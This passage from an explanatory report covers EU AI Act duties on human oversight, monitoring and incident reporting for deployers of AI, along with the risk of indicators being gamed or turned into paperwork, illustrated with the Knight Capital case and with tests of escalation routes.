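The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties apply only to uses it classifies as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Paying suppliers' invoices is not one of these uses. However, if the company began using its fraud scores to decide which self-employed contractors get work, that use could be high-risk, because the category includes some decisions about work. Under Article 25, a company that changes an AI system's purpose in this way can take on the legal duties of the system's provider, the firm that developed it and put it on the market.

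A bank that used a similar chain of components to decide on personal loans would be a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. The articles below follow *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act as the EU amended it in July 2026.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An analyst who watches the loan process but has no authority to pause it would not meet that standard.

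Under Article 26, deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks can meet the general duty to monitor by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

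Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. This comes closest to a duty to monitor a combined AI process, but it falls on each system's provider, who may see little of the other systems. The provider of the credit model can't know that a retriever has begun to supply old income statements unless the bank tells it.

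Serious incidents must be reported by fixed deadlines. Under the Act, these incidents are a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A deployer that identifies one must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than the deadline in the table.

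| Incident | Latest report after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider's reporting period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so slow escalation inside the bank may use up the provider's time. If an analyst identifies unlawful discrimination on Monday and her managers take ten days to inform the provider, the provider may have only five left. It can send an incomplete first report and add the rest later. In a process with several suppliers, the bank may not know which component is at fault, so it should inform every provider that could be responsible.

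Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Pausing the process shouldn't affect that analysis, but overwriting a faulty index might. Engineers should save a copy of the index, the model version and the logs before they roll anything back.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Articles 14 and 26 but does not name the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so those two articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, they concern high-risk systems, and the rules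 defining those systems start only on the later dates, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before then.

Systems on the market before the later dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Some providers that build both the general-purpose model and the system based on it will report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* also notes.

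### Do indicators turn into targets or paperwork?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This could easily happen to the backlog. If the company judges the head of the review team by the number of waiting invoices, clerks can clear the queue by approving faster. If they then catch 50% of the errors they see instead of 70%, the number of wrong invoices after review rises from 216 to 294 a day while the backlog indicator stays green.

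The other common complaint is that indicators produce reports that nobody uses. Knight had written procedures, regular reviews and a report signed by eight senior employees, who believed the firm complied with the market access rule. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate without noticing that it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The employees' report contained a similar mistake. The SEC found that the reviews had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that the controls existed.

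Paperwork can also divert effort from the largest risks. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, US regulators proposed new guidance on suppliers in 2026 and acknowledged that some banks had treated the 2023 version as rules and applied heightened oversight to every supplier, regardless of risk.

These objections are right about indicators that lead to no action, but Knight's experience also supports limits that trigger action automatically. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies in one of its groups. Linking the $2 million limit to the router in a similar way could have stopped the orders within seconds. One case can't show how often such links prevent losses, but Knight's reports were not an adequate substitute for an automatic shutdown.

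The company can make indicators harder to game by pairing each with a measure that gets worse when people cheat. For the backlog, that measure is the share of planted errors that clerks catch. With 200 planted errors a week, a fall from 70% to 50% would be obvious in the first week, while the indicator for the whole chain would take about two weeks to turn amber. People can also game the whole-chain indicator, for instance by leaving disputed invoices out of the sample or raising the limit. This is another reason to let the risk function draw the sample. Only the board should be able to change a red limit.

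The company should have few indicators and delete any that repeatedly turn red without changing what anyone does, so that they don't become paperwork. It should review the indicators when something changes. Certavixx Technologies argues that an annual review comes too late for a new model version and wastes time on a process that hasn't changed.

The escalation route also needs testing. Once a quarter, the risk function can send a realistic warning outside office hours, without telling the team in advance, and time how long it takes for someone with the authority to pause payments to be ready to do so. If that takes 40 minutes at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, about 280 invoices would have gone through in a real incident. The company can then decide whether to add a second person on call or let the payment agent stop automatically when nobody answers.
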